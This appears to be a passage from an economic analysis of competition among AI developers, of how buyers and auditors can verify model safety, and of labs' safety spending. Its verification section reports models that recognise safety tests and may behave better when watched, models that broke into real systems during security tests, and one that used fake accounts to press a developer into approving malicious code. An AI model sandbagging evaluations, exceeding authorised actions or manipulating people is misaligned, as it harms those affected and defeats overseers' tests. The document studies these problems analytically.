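The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent during the year, which is consistent with a capacity shortage. Later in the year, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts. Price cuts alone don't show that Bertrand competition has returned, because Cournot prices also fall when firms add capacity or their costs go down. Price cuts while chips sit idle would be stronger evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds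 at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. If OpenAI reserved computing power for the sales it had projected, it may have spare capacity.

The size of the contracts makes this more serious. While demand fills the data centres, long contracts discourage undercutting. If demand falls short, a developer has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, so selling at any price above the running cost is better than leaving them idle. The same contracts can therefore support Cournot prices when demand is strong and start a price war when it is weak. An early sign would probably be that computing rented at short notice becomes cheaper than computing under long contracts.

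Under the contracts, some developers also buy computing capacity from their rivals, which neither textbook model includes. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, and it rents a whole data centre built by xAI. Google therefore earns money when Anthropic sells more. In terms of Bonanno's model, Google gives some positive weight to Anthropic's success, which should make it slightly less eager to undercut Anthropic. Google could also hold a rival back by declining to sell it more capacity.

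### How buyers respond to prices

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Developers of closed models, which only they and their partners can offer, rarely changed the price of an existing model. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9 percent of weeks for closed models and 10.5 percent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

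Hosting open-weight models is the part of the industry closest to textbook Bertrand competition. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 in about a year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. For the same measured intelligence, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports the same gap. The fit with Bertrand competition is imperfect, because hosts often charged very different prices for an identical model.

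Since closed prices barely moved, Demirer and colleagues estimated the response to price from open-weight models. Their measure is the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. They used 32,539 daily observations and got three different answers:

| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
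| The model on each day, and lasting differences between hosts | 1.11 |

The first figure is too low because better models tend to cost more and sell more, which hides some of the effect of price. Comparing hosts of the same model removes that problem. The last figure is the most credible of the three, but its margin of error is wide, from about 0.7 to 1.5.

Even the elasticity of 1.11 is weak evidence about competition between Claude and ChatGPT. It measures how customers choose between hosts of the same model, which should be easier to swap than different models. Some of the response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which can pick a cheaper host automatically. The elasticity for AI as a whole should be lower than 1.11, because a customer who leaves one host usually goes to another instead of giving up AI.

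The estimated elasticity of 1.11 also implies margins that are hard to believe where 20 companies sell the same thing. A firm that sets its most profitable price keeps a margin equal to the price divided by the elasticity. Here that is 90 percent of the price, so a host would charge about ten times its running cost. Most likely, the estimate measures how customers respond within days, while hosts set prices with a view to customers who take months to switch.

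### Placing the market on the scale of g

New releases offer some evidence on g, which measures substitutability rather than elasticity. In the linear model, if firm 1 improves its product and neither firm changes its price, firm 2 loses g units for every unit firm 1 gains. If g is 0.5, a release that adds 100 units to Anthropic's sales would take 50 from its rival.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for such losses around three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, its use rose quickly and no rival visibly lost any, which suggests a g close to zero. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as the new model gained, and other companies' models were hardly affected. This second case is weaker evidence about g than it seems, because if customers mostly moved from one Claude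 model to another, Anthropic's total sales rose little and its rivals had little to lose.

Both cases probably understate g. OpenRouter's traffic grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, and growth that fast can hide a rival's losses. The cases also cover only a few weeks, whereas over several months xAI's cheap programming model took a substantial share of OpenRouter's traffic from Google and Anthropic.

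The number of models each customer uses is also evidence, since a customer who already uses two can switch easily. Fradkin found that popular apps sent requests to several companies' models. Demirer and colleagues, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of those using several sent over 90 percent of their traffic to one. Both findings can be true, because an app has many users who may each prefer a different model. But Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so its data are weak evidence about switching between rivals.

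*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter of 2026 compared with the previous quarter, or 3.5 percent of its revenue. Anthropic still grew by 47 percent without fully matching OpenAI's aggressive price cuts, which would have been very difficult if buyers saw the two companies' models as nearly identical. But its growth had slowed from 144 percent in the previous quarter. OpenAI's price cuts coincided with new models from both companies, so nobody can say how much of the slowdown the cuts caused.

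A reasonable guess is that g lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading closed models over a year or so. It is probably higher in programming, where customers compare results directly, and close to 1 between hosts of the same open-weight model. The running example's value of 0.5 is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured g.

In the linear model, the choice between Cournot and Bertrand makes little difference to research when g is about 0.5, but when g is 0.7 the smaller developer does almost no research under Bertrand. So the form of competition matters mainly if leading models become more alike.

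The type of competition matters more for the argument from trust, because the firm with the lower-quality product has much more reason to improve under Cournot than under Bertrand competition. A shortage of computing power should therefore encourage the less trusted developer to catch up on safety, and a glut should discourage it from doing so.

### A third firm and a cheap fringe

Adding Google to the linear model is simple. Suppose a third developer has a net value of 10, halfway between the other two, and competes with both at g = 0.5. The cheap open-weight models need different treatment, because competition between hosts keeps their prices near cost. Economists call such sellers a competitive fringe. Suppose the fringe has a net value of 7.5 and a substitutability of 0.4 with each of the two developers. It sells

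7.5 − 0.4·(q₁ + q₂)

and firm 1's margin becomes

(A₁ − 3) − 0.84·q₁ − 0.34·q₂

The fringe lowers each developer's net value by 3, which is a quarter of the larger developer's 12 and more than a third of the smaller one's 8. The table shows how much research each developer does under Cournot competition, with k = 2 as before.

| Market | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers alone | 3.82 | 1.61 |
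| With a third developer | 3.45 | 1.10 |
| With a cheap fringe | 3.71 | 1.16 |

The larger developer still does more research in both cases, and the gap grows in relative terms. With these numbers the fringe accounts for 29 percent of all units sold, which is within the 25 to 45 percent range that open-weight models had on OpenRouter in 2025. If open-weight models improve until the fringe's net value is 10, the larger developer does 3.36 units of research and the smaller one 0.81. Better free models therefore weaken both developers' incentive to do research, but mostly the smaller one's.

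This also makes it harder for trust to reverse the ranking. With only two developers, the smaller one must capture about twice as much of the value of each safety improvement as the larger one to have an equal incentive to invest. With the third developer it needs about 2.3 times as much, and with the fringe about 2.5 times.

A third firm, Google, creates problems that the table doesn't show. Google may invest the most, in which case a correct ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic would still miss the largest investor. Google also uses its models in its own search and office software, so its sales of AI models understate what it gains from making them safer. Athey and Schmutzler found that the rule that the leader invests more is less reliable with three firms than with two if the firms plan far ahead, as companies signing contracts into the 2030s presumably do.

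The fringe is a weaker rival where customers want the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used far more capable models than translators did, and that most tokens went to models well below the frontier. Customers also kept paying for closed models when open-weight ones scored as well on tests and cost a tenth as much. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in ability, or that customers worry about privacy, support or brand reputation. If reputation explains part of the price difference, some customers already pay more for a developer they trust, though not necessarily for safety.

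## Whether customers and auditors can tell which model is safer

Whether a smaller developer can have the stronger incentive to invest in safety depends mostly on how its verified share compares with its larger rival's. The verified share concerns improvements in safety, not general trust in the developer. Customers who trust a developer whatever it does may pay more for its models, but their trust gives it no reason to do more research. Evidence raises the verified share only if buyers see it and it changes when the model becomes safer.

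### What customers can check for themselves

Models are cheapest to compare on errors they make often. Suppose a law firm is choosing between a model that invents a reference in 2 percent of its answers and one that does so in 1 percent. Checking about 2,300 answers from each would usually be enough to show which is better. If a trainee checks each answer for $2, that costs about $9,200. A firm that relies on the model every day can afford this, but someone paying $20 a month for a chatbot can't.

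Testing a model's resistance to manipulation takes specialists. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described how the institute (AISI), a government research body, tried to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

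Buyers could compare models by how many hours experts need to jailbreak each one. A bank could hire its own testers for a week, although their results would go out of date as attackers found new methods. Much of the benefit of stopping jailbreaks goes to outsiders whom a malicious user might harm, so customers have more reason to pay for a test of whether a model follows hidden instructions in their email than for a jailbreak test.

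Rare failures are much harder to rule out than common ones. To be 95 percent sure that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs to run about 3,000 tasks without a failure, which costs $300 at an assumed 10 cents a task. Ruling out a failure rate above one in ten million with the same confidence takes about 30 million tasks and costs $3 million. The tasks would also have to resemble the dangerous situation closely enough for the failure to occur.

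Even a developer with full records can overlook such failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious. An investigator may therefore have to search a great deal of material, though these figures don't give a failure rate for customers because the tests ran without the safeguards of released models.

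The table sorts the three kinds of property by who can check them. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has measured the verified share.

| Safety property | Who can check it | What checking takes | Likely verified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references, ignored instructions | Businesses that sample their own work; consumers in part | A few thousand answers | High for businesses, lower for consumers |
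| Resistance to manipulation | Specialist testers | Hours or days of expert attacks on each model | Moderate for buyers who hire testers or read their results |
| Behaviour in rare, high-stakes settings | The developer, and evaluators it lets in | Millions of transcripts, and a way to interpret them | Close to zero |

### When a model recognises the test

A safety test helps buyers only if the model behaves the same way in use as it does in the test. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested,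 and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

Safety tests can rank two AI models in the wrong order if one of them behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. A rival misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96 percent of tests, evaluators see it misbehave in only 0.4 percent of them, so it looks safer than the first model.

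Buyers who know about this will give less weight to test results. In the earlier "lemons" example, where half the models were safe, buyers would pay 10 for a safe model, 4 for an unsafe one and 7 if they couldn't tell. Suppose safe models pass a test 95 percent of the time and unsafe ones 20 percent. Then 83 percent of the models that pass are safe, and buyers will pay 8.96 for one, almost 2 more than they would without a test. If unsafe models recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time, only 51 percent of those that pass are safe, and buyers will pay 7.08, less than 0.1 more than they would without a test.

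However, a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic has a more direct measure, which cheema (2026) describes and criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An automated investigator reads the model's internal states, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test influenced a particular choice. The second model found such influence in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models.

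Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For example, a model that believes it is in a simulation might take risks that it would avoid in real work, and the test would then make it look more dangerous than it is. A buyer can't correct the score without knowing the size and direction of the effect.

Experts with full access to the transcripts can disagree about this too. AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a security exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's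 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. A customer who reads that the newer models did better cannot tell which explanation is right.

Developers can make tests more realistic, and OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. But outsiders can't repeat most of these checks without the company's own records. Monitoring is also becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) studied the properties that let a second AI system catch a misbehaving agent, such as the reasoning text the agent writes as it works. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties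 are weakening, some faster than they expected.

All this lowers the verified share for behaviour in high-stakes settings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but by itself it doesn't change which company has the stronger incentive.

### What outsiders have seen

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Neither company's models did better on everything. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of those questions and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

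A rival has a strong incentive to look for faults, which makes such results more credible than a company's tests of its own products. A hospital choosing a model could also use them, since it might prefer one that declines to answer over one that guesses. But both companies have replaced those models several times since. To raise the verified share, they would have to repeat the tests with each major release, so that an improvement showed up in the next results.

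METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has had the closest look inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

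The public can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

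Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the same problem makes verification harder in general. The more an outside report reveals about how a developer improves its models, the more it helps rivals. When research improves both safety and capability, a developer may therefore have to choose between proving the improvement and keeping its lead.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and has been willing to disagree with them. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A third review, Jurkovic,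 Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on less evidence, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication, though it made no redactions.

The criticism makes METR's judgements more believable, but buyers can't use them to compare developers. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not confirmed this. So METR studied the pace of research at one company and the monitoring of agents at the other, and neither study examined how reliably the models serve customers.

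### Public rankings

The AI Safety Index, from the American think tank Future of Life Institute, ranks AI developers. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the reviewers used public data and information that the companies provided. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports top scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind.

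A customer who knew only these scores would choose Anthropic. But in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI leads in risk assessment because it runs a wider range of evaluations and works with more outside testers. The overall score combines such technical work with governance and transparency, and eWeek warns that the score doesn't certify how safely a model performs in practice. For example, OpenAI's score might not change if the company halved how often its models invent references.

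The index is better at detecting changes in policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments. The index could therefore give a developer some reason to keep its promises, if enough customers read it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, uses 100 questions to score how much companies disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed some of the questions. A company could score well by publishing a complete account of an unsafe model. More disclosure helps customers only indirectly, by giving experts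 and journalists something to examine.

### Audits that customers may never see

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main terms, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), are that each developer should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a separate team to run those controls, an outside auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee to read the auditor's reports and oversee repairs.

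The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms in part as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, so it may not stay voluntary.

The missing penalties matter less to customers than who reads the audits. Under the terms that Deutscher describes, auditors send their reports to the company's board, and the reports need not be published. Customers also learn little from whether a developer signed, because all the main American developers did. Even a public certificate would have a limited effect if every developer could pass. It would give a developer just below the standard a strong reason to improve, but it would not reward further research by one already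 above it.

A private standard may do more for customers. Deutscher also mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC developed with advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American firms. Buyers helped decide what it covers, so it is more likely to include things they would pay for.

The federal government learns more about models than most customers do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the order extends this access to certain operators of critical infrastructure. A power company that gets a month to test a model is also a customer, so the order could directly raise the verified share among a few large buyers. Other customers have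 to wait until release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups complained that the review framework was confidential and asked the president to publish it.

### Auditing computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing how developers use their computers instead of how their models behave. Each company would log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In their example disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research, 19 percent to serve customers and 4 percent for research that does not advance capabilities.

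The categories suit their aim, which is to let outsiders verify that companies have slowed down. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also makes the model safer. Training a model to resist hidden instructions would probably fall into the 64 percent, along with plain capability work. The 4 percent would contain mostly research that customers have little reason to pay for. Outsiders would therefore learn almost nothing from such a disclosure about safety-relevant capability research, the kind the duopoly model makes predictions about.

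Accuracy is another difficulty. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against companies determined to mislead, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could be larger than the whole category of non-capability research in their example.

Anthropic makes a similar proposal in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It offers to report how it divides its computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people can oversee its AI agents. It plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures from inside the company. But during METR's assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

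Governments could use compute audits to enforce an agreement on pacing. Customers would learn from these audits how much effort a developer makes, but that is a poor guide to how safe its product is, because a wasteful safety team can use as much computing power as a brilliant one.

### Business customers and consumers

Most of the checks that customers can run are more practical for large buyers. A test costs about the same however much the buyer spends on AI, so the $9,200 comparison is a minor expense for a company that spends $1 million but unreasonable for a household. Businesses also tend to be better at spotting wrong answers, because they use models for work their staff already do. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may never find out that the answer was wrong.

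Anthropic gets a larger share of its revenue from business customers than OpenAI does. Its large customers provide 74 percent of its revenue, while businesses provide half of OpenAI's. Suppose, for illustration, that business customers recognise half of each safety improvement and consumers recognise a tenth. If all of Anthropic's smaller customers count as consumers, its verified share, the average of these rates weighted by revenue, is about 0.40, and OpenAI's is 0.30.

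Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.7 times OpenAI's. Multiplying each company's revenue by its verified share makes Anthropic's incentive about 2.2 times as strong, if buyers pay for safety in proportion to their spending. The mix of customers therefore strengthens the ranking by revenue, but it couldn't easily reverse such a ranking. Even if Anthropic sold only to businesses and consumers couldn't recognise safety at all, its verified share would be twice OpenAI's, still less than the factor of 2.5 that the smaller developer needs to match the larger one in the example with cheap open-weight models.

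These numbers may overstate the advantage. Large customers bargain over fees, so the developer keeps only part of what a safer model saves them, as in Tsoy's model. Many businesses may not compare models at all, as data from Microsoft's cloud suggest. Consumers also don't depend entirely on their own tests, because the companies that build apps on AI models often choose the model for them, and newspapers report the worst failures.

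The companies' own revenue figures are fairly firm evidence that Anthropic has more customers who could check its models, but the evidence that those customers do check, and pay more when the results improve, is much weaker. Anthropic's advantage also applies mainly to reliability and instruction following, and perhaps to resistance to manipulation where a buyer hires specialists. A bank with a testing team can detect hardly more of the rare failures in high-stakes settings than a student with a free account, so the mix of customers gives neither developer much reason to invest in preventing them.

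## What developers spend on safety research and whether the ranking fits

The simplest test of these predictions would be to compare what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend on safety research. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, and the comparison lacks a figure for Google DeepMind. The definition of safety research is also loose enough that either Anthropic or OpenAI could rank first.

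### Anthropic's 6 percent

The most useful figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing between July 13 and 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company began reporting how it divides its computing power in September 2026. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

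The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 6 percent estimate leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing used to run safety classifiers, programs that screen a model's traffic for misuse. Anthropic therefore considers the estimate conservative. It also cautions that the share doesn't measure total effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model.

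That gap could be large. If a lab employs 100 safety researchers who each use 1 unit of computing and 100 capability researchers who each use 15, safety gets half the researchers but only about 6 percent of the computing.

A single week can also be misleading. If a large training run had doubled Anthropic's other research computing that week, the same safety work would have made up about 3 percent instead of 6. The 6 percent is still the only figure firm enough to use, because reports of a second one conflict. IT之家 says safety took 12 percent of the research computing that AI directs, while EconoTimes says AI-directed research was 12 percent of the total.

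Safety's 6 percent share of Anthropic's research computing is a smaller share of all its computing, because the company also uses computing to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers accounts for at most 27 to 38 percent of its spending on computing. If it accounts for that much and research accounts for all the rest, safety gets about 4 percent of the total.

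Four percent of the computing costs that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026 would be roughly $220 million a quarter. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so it could match that quarterly sum by giving safety less than 2 percent of its computing budget. The company that gives safety a smaller share may therefore spend more money on it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a much larger share, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. It planned to use that computing power over four years and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work.

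Fortune (2024), citing about six anonymous sources familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which found that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power. In both accounts, the team got far less than OpenAI had promised.

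The pledge was also vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. On the second reading, OpenAI could have fulfilled the pledge with a small share of its computing. If it had 100 units of computing in 2023 and doubled its capacity every year, five units a year would have been 5 percent of the total in the first year but only 0.6 percent in the fourth.

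Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and, in August 2026, estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20 percent more computing. The extra computing runs a safeguard, so it belongs with the classifiers that Anthropic left out of its estimate.

| Developer | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
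| Anthropic | About 6% | Safety's share of research computing in one week of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 20% | Computing promised to safety in 2023, over four years |
| OpenAI | 1–2% | Share of computing that one team reportedly received before May 2024 |
| OpenAI | About 20% | Extra computing for safety monitoring in August 2026 |

Each row measures something different. A fair comparison would need the share of research computing that each of the three companies devotes to safety over the same period, and the amount each spends on research computing in total. It would also need staff, publications and grants, counted the same way at each company.

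Staff numbers depend on who counts as a safety researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. But many other OpenAI employees worked on making ChatGPT more reliable, and much of that work is safety-relevant by the definition used here.

Publication counts leave out research that a company doesn't publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development published by the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024, and noted that companies may have good reasons not to publish some work. Grants pay for research outside the company. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants in December 2023, while its own safety team was reportedly being refused chips.

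### How the definition decides the ranking

OpenAI's work on the InstructGPT model is an early example of research that is hard to classify. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what the user wanted. They trained it on answers that people had written, then had people rank the model's own answers and rewarded it for producing the kind those people preferred.

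People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the model had to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. OpenAI presented the work as alignment research, which aims to make AI act as people intend. The work also made the model far more useful, and OpenAI later used the same approach to build ChatGPT.

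The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT therefore also illustrates Anthropic's caveat, since such an important project would hardly show up in a breakdown of computing.

A company would count InstructGPT as safety research if it classified research by purpose, but not if it classified research by its effect on capability. Classifying by purpose invites what Ren and colleagues called safetywashing, in which a company presents ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Their complaint does not apply to every safety benchmark. Resistance to jailbreaks, for instance, did not simply improve as models became more capable.

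The compute audits that Dean and Larsen propose use the second method because they are meant to verify a slowdown. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label too much work as capability research than too little, and accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect rule. They add that it hardly matters how a rule classifies work that needs little computing. This approach makes sense for slowing AI down, but it would measure safety research poorly, because that research often needs little computing.

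The two methods can rank the same budgets in opposite orders. In this invented example, developer X has a research budget of 100 and developer Y has 50.

| | Developer X | Developer Y | Who does more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that only improves safety | 4 | 6 | |
| Research that improves both | 30 | 10 | |
| Research that only improves capability | 66 | 34 | |
| Narrow definition: safety only | 4 (4%) | 6 (12%) | Y |
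| Broad definition: safety only, plus both | 34 (34%) | 16 (32%) | X |

Research that improves both safety and capabilities could outweigh the safety research counted in the published figures. On the broad definition, safety accounts for 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing. If a tenth of the rest also made its models safer, safety's share would be about 15 percent.

The duopoly model makes predictions about research that buyers pay for. Most of that research improves both safety and usefulness, and Anthropic's 6 percent estimate leaves it out, so the estimate is of limited use for testing the model. It mainly covers research that buyers have little reason to reward, and the model predicts that both firms will spend little or nothing on that.

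### What more safety computing would cost

The duopoly model treats safety research as a cost in money, but a developer that is short of chips also has to take computing for that research from customers or from capability research. Gan asks which of these two sources a regulator should choose, using a model of one lab that gives 50 percent of its computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. As in Gan's race model, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

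If the lab takes computing for safety research from customers, they get less service now, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes the computing from capability research, better models arrive later, and customers wait longer for the computing they would receive once that research is finished. Safety researchers then have more time before each new capability arrives, but the lab also spends longer at each level of danger, which offsets part of that benefit.

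In Gan's baseline, developers lose less by taking computing from customers. If they give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the period, and safety research gets more of the extra computing early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Early safety research is worth more because it makes everything that follows safer.

The answer changes if capability research takes more than about 64 percent of computing, because a small cut then causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On that basis, Gan concludes that the extra safety computing should come from capability research.

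In this model, more computing also buys less and less safety. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, because a lab also learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so the speed of learning, relative to the baseline, is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan assumes this formula rather than estimating it from data. If it is roughly right, two developers could differ widely in their safety shares but only slightly in how much they learn.

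Gan's lab has no rival and no goals of its own, so the model can't be used to predict which developer would invest more. But it suggests that the cost of safety research depends on how much a developer needs its chips for other work. In the running duopoly example, the larger developer's safety research would have to cost about 1.8 times as much as the smaller one's for the two to improve equally. A severe chip shortage at one company and idle chips at the other might create a gap that large.

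### Spending is not the same as results

Two developers can spend the same amount on safety research and get different results. Suppose each has its AI agents attempt 100 safety tasks at the same cost, and one developer's agents complete 20 while the other's complete 10. The second developer would have to spend about twice as much to match the first, yet a comparison of budgets would rank the two as equal.

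A small safety budget can also achieve a lot. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. The agents closed 97 percent of a measured performance gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week, though they worked far fewer hours. Still, $18,000 is a tiny sum for a frontier developer, and a spending total would not distinguish this project from one that cost the same and found nothing.

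### Whether publishing helps rivals too much

A developer that publishes a safety method lets its rival use it for free. How much this weakens the incentive to invest in safety research depends on who else publishes. The table uses the same two invented developers, with net values of 12 and 8 (g = 0.5, k = 2). It assumes that buyers pay in full for every improvement and that a rival can use everything a developer publishes.

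| Who publishes | Larger developer's research | Smaller developer's research |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.82 | 1.61 |
| Both | 2.89 | 1.82 |
| Only the larger | 2.37 | 2.69 |
| Only the smaller | 4.27 | 1.00 |

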